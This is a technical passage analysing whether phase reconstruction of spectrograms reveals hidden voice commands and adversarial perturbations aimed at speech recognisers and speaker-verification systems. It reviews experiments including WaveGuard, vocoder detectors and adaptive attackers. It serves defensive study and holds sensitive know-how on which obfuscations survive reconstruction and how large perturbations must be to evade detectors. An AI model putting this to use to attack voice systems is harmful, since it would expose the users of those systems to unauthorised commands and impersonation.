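*Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021) gives the general rule that an $M$-point transform of a real signal has $M/2+1$ distinct channels, so an 800-point transform has 401.

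For one second of sound, the thresholds are 16,001 magnitudes for almost all signals and 31,999 for every signal. The usual front end has 20,100, which falls between the two, and would have 40,100 with the longer transform. This comparison is rough because most STFT magnitudes combine two real measurements, the real and imaginary parts, and the lists of numbers behind those measurements are far from arbitrary. Still, 1.26 magnitudes per sample fits the theorems' result that uniqueness is likely for typical sounds but cannot hold for every sound.

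Mel features generally do not determine a single sound. Eighty bands give 8,000 numbers a second for 16,000 unknown samples. Mel values change continuously as the samples change, and by a theorem of topology no continuous function can map 16,000 independent numbers to 8,000 without giving some different inputs the same output. This holds even if a sound and its negative count as the same. A typical second of sound belongs to a family of sounds with exactly the same mel values, and that family has at least 8,000 dimensions with 80 bands and at least 3,200 with 128.

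The number of free dimensions doesn't show how different sounds with the same spectrogram are to a listener. Many of these dimensions concern phase, which matters little for recognising words, while others concern fine detail that the mel bands blur. A front end with 80 bands would need to start a new frame at least every 79 samples, slightly less than 5 milliseconds, just to produce more numbers than the audio has samples.

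## Which kinds of obfuscation disappear in the reconstruction?

Phase reconstruction can remove only obfuscation that the front end discarded before it stored the spectrogram, such as changes to the phase or to frequencies above the filter's cut-off. The algorithm then estimates this missing information. It searches for a sound that has the stored features, so any obfuscation that changed those features remains in the reconstructed audio.

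This rule undermines one of the arguments for the defence. Travers and colleagues expected reconstruction to work partly because, under certain conditions, only one sound can have a given spectrogram. If that were always true, the plain and disguised commands would have different spectrograms, and a perfect inverse would turn the disguised command's spectrogram back into the disguised command. The closer the spectrogram is to one-to-one, the more faithfully the reconstruction preserves the disguise. For the words to reappear, the two versions must have nearly the same features, and the algorithm must produce something close to the plain version.

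The ambiguity that remains in spectrograms of ordinary speech is mostly inaudible, so an attacker can't use it to hide anything.

Neither Travers et al. nor Abdullah et al. worked out how reconstruction would affect each kind of obfuscation. The predictions below are calculations, except where a named experiment supports them.

### Added tones and extra speed

The defence works against tones above 8,000 Hz, but only because of its low-pass filter. The filter removes the tones before the spectrogram is computed, so the rebuilt sound doesn't contain them. Abdullah and colleagues point out that loud high tones may also lead a listener to turn the volume down, which makes the speech underneath harder to hear. Without the tones, the speech can be played at a normal level.

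In a system without a hardware filter before sampling, a tone at 15,300 Hz would fold down to 700 Hz, in the middle of the speech frequencies, and reconstruction would preserve it. But the recogniser would receive the same tone, so an attacker has little reason to want this.

Extra speed survives the reconstruction because faster words take up fewer frames and nothing in the front end stretches them again. In preliminary experiments, Abdullah and colleagues got the best results with a speed setting of 150%, and they went up to 300% against Kaldi-DNN. Speed alone does little to disguise a command. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, cite evidence that people can follow speech compressed by up to a factor of three or four, though with declining accuracy. The neural recognisers they tested declined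 in a similar way.

A defender can slow the speech down during the reconstruction, because the step between frames is a setting of the algorithm. Placing the stored frames 15 milliseconds apart instead of 10 makes the speech 50% longer without lowering its pitch. This also reduces the overlap of 25-millisecond frames from 60% to 40%, so keeping the 10-millisecond step and interpolating extra frames would be safer.

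### Reversed blocks

Reconstruction does not remove the reversal of short blocks, even though reversal leaves the magnitudes of each block unchanged. For example, reversing the four-sample signal 1, 2, 3, 5 in blocks of two gives 2, 1, 5, 3. A window that spans the two blocks then contains 1, 5 instead of 2, 3, and the two pairs have different frequency magnitudes.

| Frame | Original samples | Sum and difference | Disguised samples | Sum and difference |
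|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 3 and 1 | 2, 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Middle | 2, 3 | 5 and 1 | 1, 5 | 6 and 4 |
| Last | 3, 5 | 8 and 2 | 5, 3 | 8 and 2 |

The table leaves out signs, as a magnitude spectrogram does. The two signals match in the first and last frames but differ in the middle one. Only 2, 1, 5, 3 and its negative fit all three frames of the disguised signal, so a perfect reconstruction returns the disguised signal or its negative.

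Ignoring the middle frame wouldn't help the defender much, because all 16 candidates for the four-sample signal would then fit equally well, and Griffin-Lim has no way to select the one that sounds like speech.

The same thing happens to real sounds, and a few steps show why block reversal splits a pure tone into several new ones. Suppose the attacker reverses a tone of frequency $f$ in blocks of length $B$, and let $t_c$ be the centre of the block that contains time $t$. The reversed sound at time $t$ is the original sound at time $2t_c-t$. With the tone written as a complex exponential, this is

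$$y(t)=e^{2\pi i f(2t_c-t)}=e^{2\pi i f t}\,e^{-4\pi i f(t-t_c)}.$$

The last factor depends only on the position within the block, so it repeats every $B$ seconds. Anything that repeats every $B$ seconds is a sum of tones at multiples of $1/B$, and multiplying by the original tone shifts all of them by $f$. The result is the set of tones given earlier, at $f+m/B$ for each whole number $m$, with amplitudes

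$$\left|\frac1B\int_{-B/2}^{B/2}e^{-4\pi i f s}\,e^{-2\pi i m s/B}\,ds\right|=\left|\frac{\sin\pi u}{\pi u}\right|,\qquad u=2fB+m.$$

A negative frequency sounds the same as the positive frequency of equal size. For 1-millisecond blocks, the formula gives these values, with amplitudes relative to the original tone.

| Original tone | Strongest new tone | Next strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 100 Hz (0.94) | 900 Hz (0.23) |
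| 500 Hz | 500 Hz (1.00) | none |
| 700 Hz | 300 Hz (0.76) | 1,300 Hz (0.50) |
| 1,100 Hz | 900 Hz (0.94) | 1,900 Hz (0.23) |

When audio is reversed in 1-millisecond blocks, the strongest new tone is always the mirror image of the old one around the nearest multiple of 500 Hz. For example, most of a 700 Hz tone's power goes to 300 Hz, because 700 is 200 above 500 and 300 is 200 below. The reversal therefore flips the spectrum in strips 500 Hz wide. Averaged over all frequencies, 77% of a tone's power goes to the mirror image and the rest scatters further away.

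This is enough to turn one vowel into something like another. In an average man's "ah", the two lowest formants are at roughly 730 and 1,090 Hz. Their mirror images are at 270 and 910 Hz, close to the formants of "oo". Formants are broader than pure tones, and about a third of the energy at 730 Hz would go to 1,270 Hz instead, so a listener probably wouldn't hear a clean "oo", but the result would hardly sound like "ah".

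A 25-millisecond frame can easily resolve such changes, because its bins are 40 Hz apart and a move from 700 to 300 Hz spans ten of them. Mel bands blur some of these changes, mainly at high frequencies. The next table shows the largest distance between a tone and its strongest replacement for some of the block lengths that worked over the air, assuming 80 evenly spaced mel bands.

| Block length | Largest shift | In mel bands, near 700 Hz | In mel bands, near 6,000 Hz |
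|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 ms (Houndify) | 500 Hz | 11 | 2.4 |
| 1.47 ms (Google) | 340 Hz | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2.00 ms (DeepSpeech) | 250 Hz | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3.36 ms (Bing) | 149 Hz | 3 | 0.7 |

The low-pass filter also removes a little of the obfuscation. The hard edges of the blocks produce energy at frequencies far above the speech, and Abdullah and colleagues describe their attack audio as stronger at high frequencies than the commands of Carlini and colleagues. But for a 700 Hz tone in 1-millisecond blocks, only about 2% of the power is above 8,000 Hz. Removing it might make the sound less harsh, but the formants would still be in the wrong places.

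Experiments indicate that reversal changes the features a recogniser receives. Ng and Lee (2021), in *Data Augmentation with Locally-time Reversed Speech for Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained recognisers with 80 mel bands on normal speech and tested them on speech reversed in blocks of 5 to 50 milliseconds. In all four collections of English and Mandarin recordings, the error rate rose sharply at 5 milliseconds, fell at 10 and 20, and then climbed again. It would not have changed if the features had stayed the same. The spectrogram of a sentence reversed in 5-millisecond blocks also showed altered pitch and formants, as well as noise from the jumps between blocks. The attack uses even shorter blocks, which move energy further.

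Listening tests by Gotoh and colleagues suggest that the same changes stop people from understanding the speech. The researchers measured how well the envelope of each narrow frequency band (the rise and fall of its strength over time) matched that of the original speech. As block length changed, this match worsened and recovered in much the same way as intelligibility. A spectrogram records these envelopes, at least down to the length of its frames. If they no longer match those of clear speech, a sound rebuilt from the spectrogram shouldn't be clear either.

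Gotoh and colleagues also shuffled the samples in each block instead of reversing them. Like reversed speech, shuffled speech became unintelligible with blocks of around 1 millisecond, but it didn't become clear again with longer blocks. Unlike shuffling, reversal preserves a block's magnitudes, so listeners seem to need the magnitudes in longer blocks.

Reconstruction could help the defender most with blocks of around 2 or 3 milliseconds, where some of the roughness might disappear in the mel bands, though it is hard to guess how much it would help without a listening test. With 1-millisecond blocks, the words are well hidden, but the damage is in the magnitudes, so the reconstruction reproduces it. With blocks of 3 or 4 milliseconds, the features are closer to normal and the reconstruction should be fairly clear, but people could probably understand much of the attack audio without it.

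### Random phase

Randomising the phase of short blocks has the same problem. In a 1-millisecond block, tones at 900 and 1,100 Hz both appear mainly in the 1,000 Hz bin, and only the phase distinguishes them clearly. From one block to the next, the phase moves back 36 degrees for the 900 Hz tone and forward 36 degrees for the 1,100 Hz tone. In a recogniser's longer frame, the two tones are five bins apart and can be distinguished by magnitude.

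When the attacker randomises the phases of the short blocks, the long frames therefore receive different magnitudes. Take a tone that completes a whole number of cycles in each block. With an independent random phase in every block, it turns into noise, and the share of its power per hertz at frequency $\nu$ is on average

$$P(\nu)=B\left(\frac{\sin\pi v}{\pi v}\right)^2,\qquad v=(\nu-f)B.$$

With 1-millisecond blocks, a 1,000 Hz tone keeps only about 4% of its power within its own 40 Hz bin. About 77% lies between 500 and 1,500 Hz. Neighbouring formants merge into one broad hump of noise, which a faithful reconstruction reproduces.

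With 25-millisecond blocks, the same formula gives a band of noise only about 40 Hz wide. The formants survive, and the reconstruction might replace some of the attacker's rough phases with smoother ones. But these blocks are close in length to the 30-millisecond segments in which Broussard's listeners still understood speech with badly degraded phases, so the reconstruction would reveal little that listeners couldn't already understand.

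Peer and Gerkmann (2022), in *Phase-Aware Deep Speech Enhancement*, found a similar dependence on frame length when using a neural network to clean up noisy speech. They combined the network's phase estimates with the noisy magnitudes, and its magnitude estimates with the noisy phases. In 32-millisecond frames, improving the phases alone brought virtually no benefit, while improving the magnitudes alone worked about as well as improving both. In shorter frames, the phases mattered more and the magnitudes less. Ten listeners' ratings for 32- and 4-millisecond frames largely agreed with the automatic scores. These results fit the calculation, although the experiment tested noise removal rather than the recovery of hidden words.

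### Commands built from features

The audio mangler of Vaidya and colleagues already performs a reconstruction, so a recogniser given its output extracts the features of the mangled sound. A second reconstruction from those features produces more or less the same noise and can't restore what the mangler removed from the original voice.

The listening tests of these attacks therefore give some idea of what a defender might hear. Across the three commands that Carlini and colleagues tested, people understood 41% of the mangled recordings and 81% of the normal ones. People might understand a reconstruction about as well as the mangled sound if its features are finer than the mangler's, and would probably understand it less well if they are coarser.

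Carlini and colleagues also tried to match features more carefully in their attack on CMU Sphinx. They first searched for samples whose cepstral coefficients matched those of a spoken command. They worked through frames of 410 samples, keeping 250 from the previous frame and choosing the other 160. This worked no better for the attacker than the mangler did. Only their later version, which doesn't start from a recording, hid the words from almost everyone.

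A command made this way has no clear original. "Okay google, take a picture" was 101 frames long, or about one second, and the program had chosen every frame to suit Sphinx. Slowing the command down might restore some of the missing duration, but the frames would still not be those of a human voice.

### Small perturbations

An adversarial perturbation works only if it changes the features the recogniser receives. An exact reconstruction keeps those features, so the recogniser would make the same mistake. A person would hear the original sentence, perhaps with a little noise.

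Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) showed in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* that a perturbation can survive the step from spectrogram to waveform. They trained one network to recognise musical genres from spectrograms and another to recognise them from waveforms. They then used the first network to compute adversarial changes to the spectrograms, and turned the altered spectrograms into sound for the second. They used a one-step attack, which makes a single change to the whole spectrogram, and a repeated attack, which makes many smaller changes.

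| Input | Accuracy of spectrogram network | Accuracy of waveform network |
|---|---|---|
| Original music | 75.64% | 77.99% |
| Rebuilt without an attack | – | 78.29% |
| After the one-step attack | 16.76% | 27.91% |
| After the repeated attack | 9.89% | 33.35% |

With ten genres, guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The conversion alone did no harm, but the perturbations still misled a network that took a different kind of input and had not been used to compute them. The repeated attack was stronger against the spectrogram network but transferred less well to the other one, presumably because it fitted the spectrogram network more closely.

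But Koerich and colleagues rebuilt the waveforms with the original phase, which they had saved separately. They also tried Griffin-Lim on 64-band mel spectrograms, but even unattacked music came out so noisy that they didn't test the waveform network on it. Their experiment therefore shows that changes to the magnitudes can carry an attack into the waveform, but not how well those changes survive phase reconstruction.

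The perturbations were also audible. They averaged 14.62 decibels below the music for the one-step attack and 20.19 decibels below it for the repeated one, so the music had about 29 and 100 times as much power, respectively. Four listeners compared attacked and unattacked versions and on average heard a difference in every pair, usually a small background noise, but they didn't think it changed the genre. A defender listening for a second message would not have heard one.

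An attacker can also plan for the reconstruction. Liao and colleagues change the features of a recording and then generate the attack audio with a neural vocoder, so the perturbation has already been through one reconstruction. When they played this audio through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it with smartphones, the recogniser still had a word error rate of 78.23%. In the example they analysed, the mel spectrogram of the attack had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the clean speech, so a listener would be unlikely to notice anything wrong in audio rebuilt from it.

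### Could smoothing or a vocoder bring back the words?

A less faithful reconstruction might remove more of the obfuscation than an exact one, because mel bands blur fine detail and some of the obfuscation is fine detail. Reversing the audio in 4-millisecond blocks, for example, disturbs the closely spaced lines that give a voice its pitch, but moves the formants by no more than 125 Hz. A reconstruction from mel bands would lose many of those lines anyway, particularly at high frequencies, and could sound like a slightly hoarse or whispered version of the command. Reversal in 1-millisecond blocks can move the formants by up to 11 bands, and blurring strong enough to hide that would also blur the vowels together.

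A neural vocoder might also leave out the clicks and roughness, which could make a moderately disguised command easier to understand than Griffin-Lim would. But if reversal has made the features of "ah" resemble those of "oo", nothing in them would lead the vocoder to produce "ah", and clear speech with the wrong sounds would be more misleading than noise.

A defender could clean the features before passing them to the vocoder. *MDD* (2025) describes such a method for protecting speaker verification. It masks parts of a mel spectrogram, adds noise, and uses a diffusion model to restore the spectrogram with the help of a transcript. A HiFi-GAN vocoder then produces the waveform, and the verification system compares its scores for the original and restored speech. Using a transcript is reasonable for verifying who is speaking, but it would be a problem for exposing hidden commands. If the defender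 supplied the recogniser's transcript, "open the door", the diffusion model could create those words whether or not they were in the recording, so a listener could not use the restored speech to check whether the recogniser was right.

A defender who has kept the audio may be able to undo block reversal more directly, because reversing the same blocks again restores the original exactly. The defender could try different block lengths and starting points and look for the result with the fewest jumps. At 16,000 samples a second, blocks of 1 to 4 milliseconds contain 16 to 64 samples, which gives about 2,000 combinations, or more if the attacker's blocks don't contain a whole number of the recogniser's samples. Echoes would make this harder for commands played in a room, and a change of speed after the reversal would make it harder still.

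This remedy is less promising when only a spectrogram is left. The second reversal would have to combine the parts of a 700 Hz tone that went to 300 and 1,300 Hz, which requires the correct phase between them. Reconstruction often gets the relative phase of distant frequencies wrong, which is normally harmless but would matter a great deal here. The remedy doesn't work for random phase, because the attacker's file no longer contains the original phases.

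Nobody appears to have tested mel smoothing, vocoders or a second reversal on hidden voice commands. The table gives the expected results for a recogniser with 25-millisecond frames.

| Disguise | Stage that removes it | Expected result of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Tones above 8,000 Hz | low-pass filter | the tones disappear and the words are clear |
| Noise at speech frequencies | none | the noise remains |
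| Extra speed | none | the speech stays fast unless the defender slows it down |
| Reversed blocks of about 1 ms | none; mel bands blur a little at high frequencies | the scrambled speech returns |
| Reversed blocks of 3 to 4 ms | mel bands, in part | the words are fairly clear, but they probably were before |
| Random phase in blocks of about 1 ms | none | the noise returns |
| Random phase in blocks of about 25 ms | the magnitude step, in part | the words are clear, as they mostly were before |
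| Command built from features | none | much the same noise returns |
| Adversarial perturbation | none reliably | the original sentence, without the attacker's words |

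## How has reconstruction performed in experiments?

Several teams have tested phase reconstruction as a defence for speech systems, but against small adversarial perturbations rather than commands disguised as noise. In nearly all of these tests, the attacked recordings sound like ordinary speech. Travers and colleagues wanted a person to listen to the reconstructed audio, whereas these researchers run it through the speech system again and check whether the output changes. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a person could understand a reconstructed hidden command. They are better evidence on how reconstruction disrupts an attack that depends on fine detail, and on how an attacker can get around it.

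### Transcribing a recording twice

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built a detector on the idea that adversarial perturbations are fragile. A recogniser usually gives ordinary speech the same transcript after a slight change to the sound, but a perturbation computed for one exact waveform may stop working. The detector transcribes a recording $x$, applies some transformation $g$, and transcribes the result. If $C$ stands for the recogniser, the disagreement between the two transcripts is

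$$D(x)=\frac{\text{single-character edits that turn } C(x) \text{ into } C(g(x))}{\text{length of the longer transcript}}.$$

The detector flags the recording if $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold. For mel reconstruction and Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser, the threshold was 0.33, so the detector flagged a recording only when the transcripts differed in more than about a third of their characters.

Mel reconstruction was one of five transformations. It rebuilds the recording from 80 mel bands and estimates the phase with Griffin-Lim or a similar algorithm. Three of the others are cruder: lowering the sampling rate and interpolating back, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and weakening the highest and lowest frequencies. The fifth is linear predictive coding, an old technique for compressing speech. It keeps a description of the vocal tract's resonances and, in this version, replaces the sound of the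 vocal folds with noise.

The researchers used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and four attacks from 2018 and 2019. Three of the attacks make the recogniser return a chosen phrase, such as "browse to evil dot com". The fourth adds one universal perturbation to every clip and is meant only to make the transcript wrong. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip has a larger disagreement than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

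| Attack | Success without a defence | AUC, mel reconstruction | AUC, other four transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Qin and colleagues, designed to be inaudible | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qin and colleagues, designed for playback in a room | 47% | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Universal perturbation | 81% | 0.97 | 0.91 to 0.92 |

Against these attackers, who had not planned for the detector, mel reconstruction was hardly better than lowering the sampling rate. Its only clear advantage was against the universal perturbation, where it classified 92% of the clips correctly, compared with 83% to 88% for the other transformations. That attack is harder to detect because a garbled transcript is closer to the original than a completely different phrase would be.

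Sometimes the reconstruction also repaired the transcript. In one clip, the attack turned "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about" into "browse to evil dot com". After mel reconstruction, DeepSpeech returned the original sentence with one letter missing. In another clip, the attack turned a sentence about finding something near some sand pits into "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After reconstruction, the transcript was "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment". This differs enough from the attacker's command for the detector to flag the clip, but it recovers nothing of the original sentence and keeps the attacker's word "appointment".

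### Why detection works better than repair

The gap between detecting and repairing is much wider in speaker verification. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attacked a verification system on 37,720 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews. The system gives each pair a similarity score and accepts the speaker if the score is high enough. The attacker knew the system but not the defence.

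They compared three reconstructions. The first ran 100 rounds of Griffin-Lim on the full magnitudes, so it changed only the phase. The second estimated those magnitudes from mel bands before running Griffin-Lim. The third used Parallel WaveGAN, a neural vocoder, on 80 mel bands. The table gives the equal error rate, the percentage of wrong decisions at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. Attack strength is the largest change to any sample, presumably in units of a 16-bit recording, whose values run from −32,768 to 32,767.

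| Processing | No attack | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 15 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88% | 74.04% | 90.57% | 95.66% | 99.33% |
| Griffin-Lim, full magnitudes | 3.93% | 39.49% | 66.73% | 80.83% | 95.23% |
| Griffin-Lim, from mel bands | 3.81% | 26.67% | 49.76% | 65.39% | 88.41% |
| Neural vocoder, from mel bands | 3.39% | 30.37% | 52.20% | 65.75% | 87.58% |

Error rates above 50% are possible because the attacker raises the scores of impostors and lowers those of genuine speakers, which reverses most decisions. All three reconstructions partly reversed this effect, but none made the system usable. Even at strength 5, the best one left more than a quarter of the decisions wrong.

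Wu and colleagues therefore used reconstruction to detect adversarial recordings. They flagged a recording when $|s-s'|$ was large, where $s$ is the score of the original recording and $s'$ is the score of the reconstructed one. The detector achieved the following AUCs.

| Processing | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 15 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin-Lim, full magnitudes | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
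| Griffin-Lim, from mel bands | 0.875 | 0.954 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Neural vocoder, from mel bands | 0.965 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

As the attack gets stronger, repair fails and detection improves. Repair has to bring the score back across the acceptance threshold, whereas detection needs only a larger shift than clean speech would show, and a stronger attack leaves more room for that shift. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system accepts scores above 0.5, and an impostor who would normally score 0.2 raises this to 0.9 with a perturbation. If reconstruction lowers the score to 0.6, the system still accepts the impostor, so the repair has failed. But the score has moved by 0.3, and if clean recordings typically move by 0.02, the attack is easy to detect.

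The vocoder was the best detector when Wu and colleagues allowed few false alarms. With a threshold that flagged 1% of clean recordings, it caught 94.76% of the attacks at strength 10, while Griffin-Lim caught 70.62% from full magnitudes and 75.04% from mel bands. At the same threshold, the vocoder flagged only 0.97% of recordings with added ordinary random noise, so it wasn't simply reacting to noise.

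### Lost detail, phase error and learned speech

Reconstruction can weaken an attack in three ways. The mel bands discard detail that may contain part of the perturbation, the estimated phase is imperfect, and a neural vocoder tends to produce sounds like those in its training data. Wu and colleagues' error rates let us roughly separate these effects.

At strength 10, Griffin-Lim on full magnitudes lowered the error rate by 24 percentage points. A perfect reconstruction would have left the attack intact, so the whole improvement comes from Griffin-Lim's errors. The attack depends on a precise pattern, which these errors can disrupt because they may well be larger than the perturbation. A change of 10 units is 1% of a sample with the value 1,000, while even good phase reconstruction typically leaves the magnitudes a few per cent off.

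Reconstructing the audio from mel bands lowered the error rate by another 17 points. Most of this drop is probably due to lost detail, but some may come from additional phase error, since Griffin-Lim has more difficulty recovering phase from estimated magnitudes. Losing the detail seems to have done little harm, because clean recordings did about as well from mel bands as from full magnitudes.

Replacing Griffin-Lim with the vocoder raised the error rate by 2.4 points. Wu and colleagues expected the opposite, arguing that a network trained on genuine speech should move an attacked recording back towards its genuine counterpart. Their error rates don't support this, since the vocoder repaired slightly less than Griffin-Lim from mel bands at strengths 5, 10 and 15, and slightly more only at 20. Its training on speech helped mainly with clean recordings, whose scores it changed less, and this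 explains why it detected attacks better without repairing them better. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the vocoder had its own settings, including 50-millisecond frames.

*WaveGuard* contains another sign that phase error matters. Mel reconstruction worked as a detector over a wide range of band counts, and Hussain and colleagues suggest that distortion from phase estimation may be the reason. If the detector relied mainly on lost detail, it should have become clearly worse with more bands, which preserve more detail. The researchers also found that the recogniser's mel features changed after reconstruction, even though the sound was rebuilt from mel features, and they attribute this to errors in estimating both the magnitudes and the phase.

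The Mask Diffusion Detector uses a diffusion model to restore blanked parts of a mel spectrogram. The results below, from *MDD*, show how varying the blanked share affected a speaker-verification system, and give an idea of how much detail a defender can safely lose. The last column is the share of attacks detected when the threshold flags 5% of clean recordings.

| Share of spectrogram blanked | Error rate, clean | Error rate, attacked | Attacks detected |
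|---|---|---|---|
| No processing | 1.4% | 73.2% | – |
| 0% | 6.0% | 19.2% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 18.0% | 96.9% |
| 25% | 6.2% | 17.6% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 27.6% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 40.6% | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| 100% | 49.4% | 50.0% | 47.6% |

Blanking 10% of the spectrogram worked best, but only slightly better than blanking nothing. Most of the protection must therefore come from the mel bands, the diffusion model and the vocoder, which the experiment didn't test separately. Blanking half the spectrogram did more harm than good. With 75% blanked, the system performed almost as well on attacked recordings as on clean ones, but only because so little of the voice remained that it was close to guessing on both. The test used 1,000 recordings altered by one type of attack, and the attacker didn't know about the defence.

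A simple comparison suggests that vocoders have no special ability to remove perturbations. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) passed attacked speech through a Parallel WaveGAN vocoder and, separately, added random noise 25 decibels below the speech (about 1/300 of its power). The attacker computed the perturbations on system A, and system B is a different speaker-verification model. The error rates are for male voices, and the word errors come from a small English version of Whisper. PESQ, the automatic quality score, is 4.50 for the original recordings.

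| Recording | Speaker errors, system A | Speaker errors, system B | Word errors | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.21% | 1.21% | 4.08% | 4.50 |
| Attacked | 56.74% | 18.01% | 4.82% | 3.64 |
| Attacked, then vocoder | 13.69% | 13.93% | 8.75% | 2.20 |
| Attacked, then noise | 13.03% | 5.92% | 4.68% | 3.16 |

On the system under attack, noise worked as well as the vocoder. On system B, where the attack had been less effective, noise removed most of the remaining harm and the vocoder removed very little. The vocoder's error rate was almost the same on both systems, so much of it probably came from the vocoder's damage to the voice. The rebuilt speech also followed the original pitch much less closely. The vocoder more than doubled the word errors, which is the most worrying result for someone who wants to know what was said. Wu and colleagues' vocoder did far less damage to clean speech,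 so the quality of the model matters a great deal.

Random noise cannot explain all of the results, though. Wu and colleagues also tried a Gaussian filter, which smooths the waveform. As the attack strength rose from 5 to 20, the filter's detection rate fell from 68.57% to 34.54%, while the vocoder's rose from 89.33% to 99.76%. Both methods used a threshold that flagged 5% of clean recordings. A transformation has to disturb the perturbation more than it disturbs the voice, and reconstruction did this better than smoothing.

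### When one side knows the other's method

Chen and colleagues also tested how well a defender with inside knowledge could remove a perturbation. They trained speech-cleaning networks on pairs of original and attacked recordings. For the attack in the table above, the best network still left an error rate of about 31% on system A, which was worse than adding noise. The networks did much better on perturbations generated by a neural network, reducing the error rate from 18.62% to 1.31%. The researchers recovered the original speech almost exactly only when they trained the cleaning network together with the network that generated the perturbations, which a defender would not be able to do against an unknown attacker.

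An attacker is more likely to know how the defence works, because defences are published in papers and public software. The results above come mostly from tests in which the attacker ignored the defence, and such tests are known to be misleading. For images, many proposed defences cleaned or transformed the input, and attackers broke them by taking the transformation into account.

Hussain and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who knew everything about the recogniser and the detector. To succeed, the attacker had to make DeepSpeech return the chosen phrase for both the recording and its transformed copy. The researchers limited how far the attacker could change any sample, measured on the 16-bit scale. Loudness in the table compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech.

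| Transformation | Limit | Average perturbation | Loudness | Phrase returned, recording | Phrase returned, copy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Weakened high and low frequencies | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
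| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel reconstruction | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel reconstruction | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel reconstruction | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |

The three cruder transformations, which had looked almost as good as mel reconstruction before, failed completely. The attacker had made the two transcripts agree, while the transformations still caused a few errors in clean speech, so attacked clips looked more normal than clean ones and the AUCs were below 0.5.

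Mel reconstruction kept an AUC of 0.97 at a volume limit of 500. But even before reconstruction, the attack produced its exact phrase on only 34% of the recordings, so many of the clips counted as detected attacks were near misses, with an average of 11% of the characters wrong. The more useful result is that the attacker could not get any clip to return the phrase both before and after reconstruction at this volume.

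The detector failed only when the average perturbation reached about 2,460, some 30 times the size needed without a defence. At that size, the perturbation's peak was about 18% of the speech's peak (about −15 dB), which is clearly audible. Hussain and colleagues cite −31 dB as roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Even with perturbations this large, the attacker got the exact phrase from the rebuilt copy in only 31% of cases, although most of the other results were close.

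Making perturbations louder is not enough to defeat the detector. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 when the researchers took perturbations computed without regard to the defence and scaled them up to a limit of 8,000. The attacker also needed an accurate model of the reconstruction, and a rough approximation did not work.

Mel reconstruction protects a recogniser by forcing an attacker who knows about the defence to use louder perturbations. This makes it much harder to pass a recording off as normal speech, but it does not hinder someone making a hidden voice command, which is already a harsh and obvious noise. The detector might not react to such a command at all. Hidden commands that survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone may well survive reconstruction too, and the transcripts from before and after reconstruction would then agree.

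Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) reached a much less encouraging result in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. They used a vocoder, Parallel WaveGAN, to repair recordings before a system picked the speaker out of 40 candidates. The table gives the system's accuracy under a standard repeated attack at three strengths. The strengths are measured on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, and correspond to about 3, 33 and 328 units of a 16-bit recording.

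| Defence | Attacker's knowledge of the vocoder | Strength 0.0001 | Strength 0.001 | Strength 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Vocoder | approximate | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Vocoder | exact | 94.7% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Loud random noise | – | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Loud random noise, then vocoder | exact | 95.2% | 93.3% | 86.7% |

The defence was nearly perfect against an attacker who could only approximate the vocoder, but at the highest of these strengths it gave no protection against one who could calculate exactly how each change to the recording would affect the vocoder's output. Random noise protected better, and adding the vocoder to it weakened that protection at strength 0.01. The noise was so loud that Joshi and colleagues had to train the speaker system to cope with it.

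In speaker verification, the same vocoder gave little protection against an attacker with exact knowledge. At an attack strength of 0.0001, it lowered the equal error rate from 48.89% to 23.98%. At 0.001, the rate was 50% with or without the vocoder. Adding noise before the vocoder lowered this to 27.89%, but raised the error rate on clean speech from 2.20% to 21.29%, which is too high for uses such as banking.

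Joshi and colleagues' vocoder repaired recordings almost perfectly for identification, while Wu and colleagues' vocoder left about half the verification decisions wrong against a much weaker attack. This may be because a partial repair helps less in verification. To identify one of 40 people, the system only needs to rank the right speaker first, whereas in verification the score for every pair of recordings must fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold.

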